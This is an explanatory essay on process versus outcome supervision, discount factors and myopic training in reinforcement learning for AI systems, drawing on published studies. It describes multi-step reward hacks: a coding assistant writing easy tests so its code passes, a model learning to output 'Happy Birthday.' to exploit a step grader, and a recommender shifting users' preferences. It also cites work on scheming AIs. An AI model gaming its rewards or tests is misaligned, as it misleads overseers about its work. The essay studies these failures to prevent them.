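# Process supervision, myopia and the length of the optimization horizon

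## Rewarding steps, rewarding outcomes and looking ahead

Process supervision trains an AI system with feedback on individual steps of its work, such as the lines of a mathematical solution, while outcome supervision gives feedback on the result, such as the final answer. The difference matters for AI safety because a system rewarded for results may find ways of getting them that its designers would reject, and a long chain of actions gives it more room to do so. Feedback on steps looks like a remedy. However, where the feedback goes is a separate choice from how far into the future training makes the system optimize, and a designer can change either without changing the other. Process supervision therefore doesn't necessarily make a system short-sighted, though people often assume it does because each step has its own reward.

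### The basic terms in one task

Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to book a room for a forty-person workshop. The assistant writes a plan and shows it to a manager, emails three venues, bargains with the cheapest, confirms the booking and sends the participants the address. To make the assistant better at such jobs, the company uses *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which a system tries things, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

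The *policy* is the rule the system uses to pick its next move from everything it has seen so far. With a language model, the model itself is the policy. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses this setup for school arithmetic. The model takes in the problem and the steps written so far, then produces the next step.

A *step* is a stretch of behavior that ends when the system receives a reward or a response it can react to. The booking job has five steps, because someone answers after the plan and after each round of email. The designer could instead count every word as a step, or the whole correspondence as one. In the arithmetic experiments, each line of the solution is a step. An *episode* is a complete run of the task, which in the booking job goes from the plan to the email with the address.

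A *reward* is the number that training assigns to what the system did. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not maximize the reward of the present step alone. It maximizes the *return*, the sum of present and later rewards, often with the later ones scaled down. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards for successive steps, the return that counts for the first step is

G₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

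where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. Say that only the fifth step of the booking job earns anything, namely 1 point for a confirmed room. At γ = 1 the plan gets full credit for that point. At γ = 0.9 it gets 0.9⁴, about 0.66. At γ = 0 it gets nothing, and the reward for the room has no effect on how the assistant plans.

The return is also a rough answer to the problem of *credit assignment*, working out which steps deserve credit for a later reward. Suppose the assistant got a discount from the cheapest venue by falsely claiming that a rival had offered a lower price. A reward for a cheap booking then strengthens the lie along with the sensible plan and the polite first email. A single number at the end of the episode doesn't show which of these steps led to the cheap booking, or which the company would have forbidden.

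### Two places to put the feedback

Under outcome supervision, the company checks at the end whether the workshop has a room and what the room cost. Under process supervision, a person or a program grades the plan, the inquiry and the bargaining email separately. A grader who knows of no rival offer can mark down the email for lying about one.

The distinction took its present shape in 2022. That April, Ought, the organization behind the AI research assistant Elicit, published a post by Stuhlmüller and Byun that placed machine learning systems on a spectrum. Outcome-based systems are at one end, and designers optimize them end to end according to how well the whole system works. Process-based systems are at the other end and are "built on human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps." The post compares process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope,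 which engineers expected to work because they understood its deployment plan and knew its modules, rather than because they had watched many such telescopes unfold.

Stuhlmüller and Byun thought most systems would end up somewhere between process-based and outcome-based, and they gave the example of a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns on its past trades, launches and hires. A process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, and the supervisor has AI tools to help examine them. An adviser in the middle also imitates decisions that people make in advance, but when several look equally good, it uses a prediction of some long-term metric to choose among them.

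Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind then ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome feedback on a natural language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade school math word problems. Part of the comparison was between *reward models*, models that learn to predict the score a piece of work should get. For the process-supervised reward model, human annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, and the model learned to predict after each step whether the solution was correct so far. The outcome-supervised reward model also made a prediction after each step, but it learned to predict whether the finished solution would reach the right answer, so its score at each step was still a score for the outcome.

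*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study on harder competition problems, made the terms widely known. Human labelers rated each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the team released 800,000 of these labels. Most people now use the paper's definitions, in which outcome supervision is feedback on a final result and process supervision is feedback on each intermediate reasoning step. The study provides no evidence about short-sightedness, however, because the team did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used their reward models only to pick the best of many finished solutions, and "supervision" in the paper means supervision of the reward model. They also combined the step scores into one number per solution by multiplying the probabilities that each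 step was correct.

Later usage has stayed close to this. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as fine-grained reward feedback based on the quality of each intermediate step. This definition specifies where the feedback goes, but not whether the reward for step four should also strengthen step one.

### One name for two ideas

Part of the confusion comes from the experiments. Uesato and colleagues trained the policy by sampling many candidates, keeping the best and training the model to imitate them. In the process version, they treated each step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the reward model picked one, and the solution continued from there. In the outcome version, the model wrote 96 complete solutions and the reward model picked among those. The process version therefore differed in two ways, because it evaluated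 steps instead of complete solutions and also optimized over one step at a time instead of a whole solution. That was a reasonable way to build the two methods, but a reader who sees only the labels "process" and "outcome" can easily attribute the effects of the shorter horizon to the change in what was evaluated.

The same paper makes a safety argument that depends on the shorter horizon. If an assistant deals with the same users repeatedly and training optimizes their total satisfaction, the assistant may nudge them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues argue that if users instead rate individual actions, a later change in their preferences does not affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not optimize for the change. This is right as long as each action is reinforced only by its own rating. If the ratings are summed into a return,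 an action that changes a user's preferences also gets credit for the better ratings that follow. The argument therefore requires both ratings of single actions and a horizon of one action, although the term "process-based feedback" refers only to the ratings.

The other source of trouble is that "process-based supervision" has referred to two different proposals. Ought's version emphasizes steps that people can understand. Its post proposes breaking a long task into subtasks that make sense on their own, checking those directly, and limiting the opaque computation and opaque memory inside each. It describes turning "long-horizon tasks" into "short-horizon tasks", but "horizon" there means how long a task takes and how long one waits for its results. Designers would optimize each component for its local role, but the post doesn't specify how long such a role may last or whether the grade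 for a later step may reinforce an earlier one.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes something different in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He considers a system whose training tasks have the form "produce a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans". The reward depends on whether the plan makes sense to the people who read it, not on what happens when someone carries it out. He reasons that the system can then gain reward only through the fairly simple process of influencing a reader's approval, and gains nothing by manipulating the wider world. In the same set of options, he lists myopic systems separately, describing them as systems that want a good result immediately and don't care about the situation days or even hours later.

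In a long comment thread in 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to work out what the proposal meant, and Karnofsky rejected several of his readings in replies collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*. Byrnes first took the proposal to be about how long a system works between inspections. He described a scale from a single layer of GPT-3's computation, through the 96 layers that produce one token of text, to a program that runs unchecked for three days before its owner looks at the bank balance. Karnofsky agreed that this length matters but called it "a different distinction". He cared about whether training responds to the fact that X was achieved or to the judgment that Y seems a well-reasoned step toward X.

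Byrnes then asked what counts as a step, and whether sitting on his couch for an hour, thinking, and writing down a plan would be one step or thousands. He suspected that the word was being used in two senses: a chunk of work that ends in something people can inspect, and a chunk so small that no dangerous scheming fits inside it. Karnofsky said he did not intend the second sense, and that a system might have plenty of scope for bad behavior within a step. He hoped only that training would never *reinforce* such behavior, because graders would rate proposed steps "without knowing how they will turn out".

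An example from Byrnes showed that this was not yet enough. Suppose a system with unmonitored internet access is working on a cheaper lidar sensor (a device that measures distance with laser light). Before proposing its first step, it breaks into a website and reads a textbook that it should have paid for, which helps it write a better proposal. Nobody grades the results of carrying out the proposal, but rewarding the proposal also reinforces the break-in, because the reward covers everything the system did to produce it. Karnofsky replied that one could restrict what the system does while it generates the alternatives for grading, for instance by keeping it away from browsers. In the version the two finally agreed on, graders judge a proposal before anyone acts on it, and the grade changes only the thinking that led to that proposal.

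This second idea does restrict the horizon. If no training signal passes through the period in which actions play out in the world, training cannot strengthen a step for its later effects. Ought's idea does not restrict the horizon, because a company could check every one of the assistant's emails for clarity and honesty, as Stuhlmüller and Byun would like, and then train the assistant to maximize the sum of the grades over the whole booking.

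Everyday phrasing also blurs the distinction between rewarding outcomes and training over long horizons. *Success without dignity*, another essay by Karnofsky, describes training on the "outcomes of long episodes" as the alternative to be wary of. Outcomes and long episodes do tend to occur together in practice, but an outcome can also come after ten seconds.

### Four separate questions

To describe a training scheme without these ambiguities takes four answers.

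1. *Where is the evaluation placed?* It can follow each step or wait for the end of the episode. This is the difference between process supervision and outcome supervision, and nothing more.

2. *What does the evaluator look at?* Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who rates intermediate steps may judge the steps themselves or may defer to how they turned out. Outside mathematics the second is common. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that for AI agents the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so that developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. An evaluator can also look forward and reward a step for how useful it will probably be later. Such *non-myopic approval* is one half of MONA, a method that trains on one step at a time.

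3. *How far ahead does training optimize?* The *optimization horizon* is the number of later steps whose rewards help to reinforce or discourage the present one. Where that number is zero, so that only the reward for the present step counts, the training is *myopic*.

4. *How far ahead does the trained system plan?* A system has *myopic cognition* if it gives no weight to anything after its present step. This is a property of what comes out of training, and the training procedure does not settle it by definition. Karnofsky himself allowed that a system might pick up unintended long-range goals by generalizing badly from step-by-step rewards, though he thought this less likely than in a system that training had rewarded for such behavior.

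The schemes described above give different answers to the first three questions. None of them comes with a measurement that would answer the fourth.

| Scheme | Where the evaluation is placed | What the evaluator looks at | How far ahead training optimizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ought, process-based systems | Each subtask | Whether the step is sound and understandable | No rule |
| Uesato and colleagues, process version | Each line | Whether the solution is correct so far | One line |
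| Uesato and colleagues, outcome version | The complete solution | The predicted chance of a right final answer | The whole solution |
| Lightman and colleagues | Each line | Whether the line is correct and reasonable | Does not apply, as no policy is trained by reinforcement learning |
| Karnofsky | A random sample of steps | How good the step seems before anyone knows its results | The sampled step |

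## What the optimization horizon is and what sets it

A training scheme's optimization horizon, or how many later steps' rewards count for the present step, follows in simple cases from its objective, the quantity that training pushes the policy to make as large as possible. Let r(t) be the reward for step t, and let E stand for an average over the ways the episode might go. For the action at step t, ordinary reinforcement learning and myopic training have these two objectives:

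Full return: E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + γ³ r(t+3) + … ]

One step: E[ r(t) ]

The one-step objective is the full return with γ = 0, because multiplying every later reward by zero leaves only r(t). *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) writes both objectives in essentially this form and describes the one-step version as having an effective horizon of 1, which counts the present step and no later ones.

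In the booking job, the one-step objective credits the plan only with the manager's grade, which may well include a guess about how the bargaining will go. The horizon is still zero because training uses that guess rather than how the bargaining actually goes.

### Fading, cutting off and blocking later rewards

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, rewards count for smoothly less the later they come. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At γ = 0.99, its weight is about 0.90, so a small change in γ makes a large difference to how far ahead training optimizes. The alternative is to truncate, which means counting only the rewards within a fixed number of steps.

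| Steps ahead | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight with truncation after 10 steps and γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0 |

Discounting never reduces a reward's weight to zero. At γ = 0.9, a reward of about 38,000 points a hundred steps ahead counts as much as 1 point now, so a scheme with a large enough payoff can still be worth setting up. Truncating the horizon before that step gives the reward no direct weight, however large it is.

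Farquhar and colleagues propose a version of truncation that they call M-step myopia, with the objective

E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + … + γᴹ r(t+M) ] + a(t+M+1)

where a is an overseer's approval, which stands in for everything past the cutoff. Raising M moves the scheme from myopic training toward ordinary reinforcement learning.

Later rewards can still have an indirect effect, so the cutoff is less clean than it looks in the formula. With M = 1 in the booking job, the plan gets credit for its own grade and the inquiry emails' grade, while the inquiry emails get credit for their own grade and the bargaining email's grade. Training therefore shapes the inquiries to suit the bargaining, and the plan to suit those inquiries. The bargaining grade affects which plans score well even though it is not in the plan's objective. Farquhar and colleagues say the effects of this coupling are hard to predict,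 but they expect them to be more benign than those of optimizing for the later rewards directly.

They also treat it as a rule of thumb that a longer horizon gives a more capable system with more room for multi-step reward hacks. They saw roughly this pattern when they varied M in a small simulated world. But in a three-step problem they constructed, a policy optimized one step at a time happens to take the best path and earns 91 points, while a policy that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and gets −91.

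A designer can also fix the places where credit stops. Byrnes wrote out the version that he and Karnofsky had agreed on as a procedure of this kind in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). It works as follows:

1. The AI thinks in a sealed setting. It may have a stored copy of the internet, but it cannot send data out or talk to people.
2. It proposes a step that it cannot carry out from inside, such as an email that a simple script could send.
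3. For a small, random share of proposals, people freeze the run before anyone acts on the proposal and judge how reasonable it looks, perhaps next to alternatives that the AI produced from the same starting point.
4. Their judgment is the only training signal, and it updates only what the AI did since the previous step ended. The update treats everything earlier as fixed.

When nobody audits a proposal, the script carries it out and the AI thinks about what to do next. The AI can therefore work on its own most of the time, although training never uses the results.

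An M-step window moves along with the policy, so every step gets credit for the M steps after it, whereas Byrnes's boundaries are fixed. For example, the AI might brainstorm for five hours in a way that no human can follow and then propose an email. A good grade for the email reinforces all five hours of brainstorming, but the reply to the email reinforces nothing. The procedure also avoids the coupling in M-step myopia if the auditors judge the proposal without seeing what the AI would do next. However, it doesn't limit how far ahead training optimizes inside the sealed period, and Byrnes expects training to encourage planning and the pursuit of subgoals there.

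### What counts as a step

All these devices count in steps, so the horizon depends on where the designer draws the boundaries between steps. Suppose a chatbot writes an answer of 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If each turn of the conversation is a step, myopic training reinforces all 5,000 tokens according to the grade for the finished answer. If each token is a step instead, a single grade at the end reinforces only the last token at γ = 0. Step size also matters at higher discount factors. At γ = 0.99 per turn, the grade for the next turn keeps 99% of its weight, whereas at γ = 0.99 per token, the grade at the end of the answer has a weight of about 10⁻²² for the first token.

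But if training gives every token full credit for the final grade, it makes no difference whether one calls the answer one action or 5,000. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, shows this for the basic *policy gradient*, a method that makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the gradients of these terms, that is, the directions in which to change the model to make each token more likely. The two ways of counting give these updates:

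Whole answer as one action: R g₁ + R g₂ + R g₃ + …

Each token as an action: G₁ g₁ + G₂ g₂ + G₃ g₃ + …

Here R is the total reward for the answer, and G₁, G₂ and so on are the sums of the rewards from each token onward. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, each of these sums equals R, and the updates are identical.

When some rewards arrive before the final token, the two versions produce different updates. The one-action version credits the thousandth token with rewards for the first 999, which it cannot have influenced. This cancels out on average but adds noise. Jang published the note partly to correct his earlier claim that treating each token as an action was noisier. Both versions give the first token credit for all the rewards that follow, so neither is short-sighted. To shorten the horizon, training has to drop or discount the later rewards.

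Farquhar and colleagues observe that most tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of dialogue or one request to a web server. For a fixed M, smaller steps mean a shorter horizon. They advise designers to set the boundaries so that each step is as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm within it. That step may be a long stretch of work for a weak agent and very short for a strongly superhuman one, though they don't know how short.

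### The episode on paper and the span that training rewards

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might feign good behavior during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) warns that the horizon a designer has in mind can differ from the one that training actually rewards. He distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit that the designer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action over which training directly penalizes a system for ignoring consequences.

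The length of the incentivized episode depends on which consequences of an action can affect the updates to the system. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, since no update depended on anything later, but it can be much shorter. Carlsmith counts only consequences that occur before an update and influence it. An update based on a supervisor's forecast therefore doesn't extend the incentivized episode, although he points out that a perfect forecaster could produce exactly the same updates as waiting for the results. The definition leaves open whether a system acquires goals that reach beyond the episode.

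In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day whether to take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode. An agent that always gives will earn 10 points on most days, and one that always takes will earn 1. Carlsmith's understanding, after talking to several researchers, is that at least some algorithms still don't train the agent to give. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 11 points for taking and 10 for giving. If yesterday's agent took, it gets 1 point for taking and 0 for giving. Taking is better by one point in either case, and the update never credits today's reward to yesterday's choice. He calls this understanding hazy. In a footnote he worries that an agent might get an unusually strong update on a surprisingly good day, which could at first reinforce the policy that led to such days.

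Language model pretraining shows how the intuitive episode can be too short. A transformer, the usual architecture for these models, reuses what it computed at earlier tokens when it predicts later ones, so correcting a later error also changes the earlier computation. Each next-token prediction might still seem to be its own episode because it gets a separate score, and Carlsmith mentions this as a trap. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured the effect by blocking the corrections that later predictions make to earlier computation, which they call myopic training. This is much like what Byrnes does at the end of a step, with a single token as the step.

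In their artificial task, the model receives a random number at each position. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but with probability p it has to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to compute the sine of each number as it arrived, before the result was needed. At p = 0.1 its error was 0.016, while the myopically trained model had an error of 0.97, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. At p = 0.01, where most of the sines are never needed, the errors were 0.096 and 1.10, respectively.

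On real text the effect was much weaker. For a small model such as GPT-2, blocking the corrections barely hurt its predictions, apparently because what helps to predict the next token also tends to help with later ones. The effect grew with model size and was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In pretraining, though, the later text comes from the data, so the model can prepare for it but can't steer it toward something easier to predict.

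### Looking ahead with a discount factor of zero

In reinforcement learning, a system's actions do affect what comes next, and Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether γ = 0 is enough to make training ignore this. Their agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on its present move and the one before:

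| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point now and loses it a full point at the next step. An agent that maximizes its return should therefore cooperate if γ is above 1/2, and an agent that maximizes only the present reward should defect. An agent passes this test by defecting, because regular cooperation would mean that training had rewarded it for looking ahead.

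The agent's policy had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. When Krueger and colleagues trained it at γ = 0 with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, it almost always learned to defect. They then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. Every few steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and γ stayed the same, but the agents now often learned to cooperate, especially when populations were large and replacements were frequent.

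One reason is that the outer loop ranks learners by their reward at the last step of the interval. A learner that cooperated on the step before gets an extra point on that last step, so the outer loop is more likely to copy it, even though every update inside the loop pushes toward defection. The outer loop therefore extends the optimization horizon beyond one step, and this isn't visible in the inner objective.

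This can't be the full explanation, because cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also picks up a correlation between cooperating now and being better off, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before. They ran a control for each mechanism. For the first, they used a different outer loop that maximized the summed reward over the interval, and cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. For the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which here keeps an average of the reward for each action. An agent that mostly repeats itself tends to see cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −1/2, so cooperating can look as good as defecting even at γ = 0.

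In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time. The researchers had to start it after a cooperative move and give it an invented memory of a bad experience with defecting, and without this kind of start it always learned to defect. The result refutes the idea that γ = 0 guarantees short-sighted behavior, but it is weak evidence of how often agents with γ = 0 behave otherwise in practice.

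Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender to see what such an incentive might do outside a game. The recommender learns to predict which article a user will click. In the simulation, showing an article makes that type of user more interested in its topic, and users who dislike what they see become less likely to return. The recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. This extra drift appeared only once accuracy passed 60%. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, so the finding is that the outer loop increased it.

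How much this applies to other training setups depends on how strongly they select among policies. Copying the best learners every few steps is strong selection. Carlsmith notes that when researchers try several training methods and keep the one that works best, this is also an outer loop, though he thinks its selection pressure will usually be weak compared with the direct updates.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of a learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the prisoner's dilemma, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although small populations with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also kept all the Q-learning runs from being mostly cooperative. In the news recommender, it did not noticeably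 reduce the drift under population-based training. The researchers think it doesn't suit that setting because the copies diverge, and the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, later used the same recommender to test a different approach. They leave the horizon unchanged but remove the reward the recommender could gain by changing users' preferences. Training scores each action as if those preferences had developed as they would have under some default action, so the recommender can still optimize far ahead for everything else. This reduced the change in users' preferences in their tests with population-based training. But the designer has to specify in advance which part of the world the system shouldn't gain by changing. The designer also needs a causal model of how actions affect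 that part, because for effects more than one step ahead, experiments alone can't separate the reward gained by changing it from the reward gained in other ways. The recommender may still change users' preferences as a side effect.

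## Step rewards can be maximized far into the future

The belief that process supervision makes a system short-sighted rests on an argument that people rarely write out in full:

1. Under process supervision, every step gets its own reward.
2. The reward for a step affects only how training reinforces that step.
3. So training never reinforces a step for what happens later.
4. A system that training never reinforces for what happens later does not look ahead.

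The first premise is true by definition, and the last is a separate claim about the trained system. The second is false as a general statement, and the argument fails without it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of step rewards, so the reward for step four also strengthens or weakens steps one to three. Pure outcome supervision is the special case in which every reward except the last is zero. The second premise becomes true only if the designer changes this setup, for example by setting γ to 0 or by treating each step as a separate episode, as Uesato and colleagues did.

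Some developers let later step rewards count on purpose. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trains language models on math problems with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It uses these scores on problems where all of the model's attempts were wrong, because checking the final answers then gives the model nothing to learn from. Each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones, as in the return at γ = 1. The researchers argue that a step can look good in isolation and lead nowhere, while a doubtful step can make a correct solution possible, so later scores are further evidence of whether the step was useful. When they credited each step with only its own score, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse on five of six math tests, and neither version solved anything on the sixth. On MATH-500, accuracy was 38.4% instead of 41.6%. They tested this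 only on the smaller of their two models, so it is modest evidence that the longer horizon helps. But the method is a counterexample to the second premise regardless of these results, because it combines a score for every step with a horizon that reaches the end of the solution.

### A choice between two kinds of tests

An invented example shows how much the horizon can matter when the step rewards stay the same. A coding assistant writes tests for a program, then writes the program. A reviewer scores the tests on how well they would catch mistakes, and the code's score is the share of tests it passes. Thorough tests score 0.8, but they expose bugs, so the code scores only 0.6. Easy tests score 0.7, and the code passes all of them, scoring 1.0.

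| First step | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Return at γ = 0 | Return at γ = 0.25 | Return at γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| Easy tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.7 |

At γ = 0, training favors thorough tests, since only the reviewer's score for the tests counts. At γ = 1, it favors easy tests, which lower the assistant's score by 0.1 points now but raise it by 0.4 points at the next step. Training favors easy tests whenever 0.4γ is greater than 0.1, so at any γ above 0.25. The scores are the same in each case, and the company uses process supervision throughout.

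With the longer horizon, the assistant learns a *multi-step reward hack*, a combination of steps that earns a high reward but that the designer would reject. Writing easy tests loses points on its own, but the code gets a perfect score only because the tests were easy. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a similar task.

A stricter reviewer could prevent the hack even at γ = 1. If easy tests scored 0.2, their return would be 1.2, less than the 1.4 for thorough tests. However, the penalty has to exceed everything the bad step gains later. Suppose the assistant writes ten pieces of code after the tests, and each scores 0.4 points more if the tests were easy. The later gain is then 4 points, and if scores run from 0 to 1, no score for the tests can outweigh it.

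### An outcome reward split into steps

Step rewards can also be an outcome reward in another form. Suppose a grader follows a three-line solution to a math problem and keeps estimating the chance that it will end in the right answer. The estimate is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first line and 0.4 after the second. The third line gives the right answer, so the last value is 1.0. If the reward for each line is the change in the estimate, the rewards add up to

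(0.7 − 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.7) + (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.5

The two middle estimates each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving the last value minus the first. This is called a telescoping sum. If the answer had been wrong, the last value would have been 0 and the total −0.5, regardless of the middle estimates. The starting estimate is the same for every solution to the problem, so a learner that maximizes this sum maximizes the chance of a right answer, as it would under outcome supervision.

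Developers use rewards of this kind. *TACO* (2026), which describes a method for training AI systems to use tools, measures how correct a probe of the system's reasoning is before and after the system uses a tool, and rewards the change. According to the paper, this reward affects how fast credit flows and where it goes, but not which behavior is best. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) starts by rewarding the change from each score of a language model's reasoning to the next. Over a complete response, these changes add up to a single bonus at the end, so the developers don't need to compute the scores in between.

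The general rule goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. They studied *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to help a system learn faster. The danger is that the extra rewards also change which behavior earns the most. Their solution, *potential-based reward shaping*, starts with a *potential* Φ(s), a number that says how promising a state s is. For a step from state s to state s′, the designer adds

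F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, using the same γ as in the return. The discounted extra rewards from state s to the end of the episode telescope to −Φ(s), provided that the potential is zero at the end. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. With the extra rewards, it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The potential depends on the state and not on the action, so the best action in each state stays the best, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) states the theorem that extra rewards of this form, and no others, guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds for any potential, even an inaccurate one, as long as it is zero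 in every state that ends an episode. A potential that isn't zero there leaves a bonus or penalty at the end, which works like an additional outcome reward.

The three-line solution fits this scheme exactly, with an outcome reward of 1 for a right answer, potentials of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 before the three lines, and a potential of 0 at the end. With γ = 1, the first two lines earn 0.2 and −0.3, and the third earns 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

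Whether training favors the line that earns −0.3 depends on the horizon. Suppose this line is an odd-looking substitution that always leads to the right answer, but the grader doesn't detect this and lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 0.4. The model could instead expand the expression in the usual way, which keeps the estimate at 0.7 but leads to the right answer only 60% of the time.

| Second line | Reward for the line itself | Average reward for the line and what follows, at γ = 1 |
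| --- | --- | --- |
| Odd substitution | −0.3 | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Usual expansion | 0 | 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 |

Training at γ = 0 discourages the substitution because it counts only the immediate loss of 0.3 points. If training covers the full horizon, the 0.6 points for the next line outweigh that loss, so the model learns to make the substitution.

The two learners choose differently here because the grader is wrong. If the substitution really worked only 40% of the time and the expansion 70% of the time, both learners would choose the expansion. Good estimates can therefore make a one-step learner choose as if it were looking ahead, which is why MONA combines one-step training with far-sighted approval. But only the full-horizon learner can correct for bad estimates, because it learns from the actual outcome.

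Recovering the lost reward later is a problem if the overseer wants to discourage a method, not just predict whether it will succeed. Suppose the grader lowers its estimate to 0.4 because the model copied from an answer key. If the copied answer turns out to be right, a full-horizon learner gets the lost reward back. It would not get back a fixed penalty for copying. Such a penalty can change which policy is best, but the overseer wants that change here.

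The cancellation also requires the γ in the extra reward to match the one in the return. At γ = 0, the extra reward is −Φ(s), which is the same for every action, so proper shaping gives a one-step learner no guidance. The one-step learner in the example gets guidance only because its rewards are plain differences between estimates. With plain differences and a γ between 0 and 1, the later points offset part of the loss, and the substitution is the better choice when γ is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

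Real systems often fit the theorem only loosely. *TACO* applies its reward to groups of complete attempts and rescales it, so the paper treats the theorem as an argument that the method is sound, not as a guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) covers step rewards that lack the required form entirely, and warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favor longer runs or delay the end of a task. For instance, if a grader gives 0.1 points for every sound line, twenty sound lines earn four times as much as five, even if five would have solved the problem.

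### Summing scores or taking the lowest

Whether training works can depend on how developers combine the step scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on the step labels OpenAI released with the study by Lightman and colleagues. They then used it to train three Qwen language models on about 8,000 competition problems. In the standard version, each step's credit was the sum of its own score and all later scores. Training collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, the 7-billion-parameter math model averaged around 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

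One solution from training shows how this happened. It had three planning steps and six calculation steps, with mistakes in the later calculations. The planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The first calculation step scored well, at 0.90, but the poor scores after it lowered its credit to −0.17. Training therefore made the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, and the model eventually learned to plan without solving anything. If each reward affected only its own step, as the second premise claims, training would have made that first calculation step more likely.

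Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and each later step gets zero. They approximated this by giving low scores much more weight than high ones. In the same solution, the new rule made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong one. Credit also stays within the range of a single score, so a model can't keep increasing it by adding steps that score well.

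With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. The math model averaged 49.3%, about as good as the 48.3% it averaged when the researchers rewarded only right answers. It also reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in only about 30% as many updates.

Using the minimum still did not make the process reward model safe to optimize. Around update 270, the process reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Because the process reward model scores text from left to right, it gave these replies high scores without any information about whether a solution would follow. This happened in every run that used process rewards alone. When the researchers also checked the final answers for a tenth of the problems, training was stable and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. In another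 variant, the calculation of credit favored solutions with fewer steps, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step.

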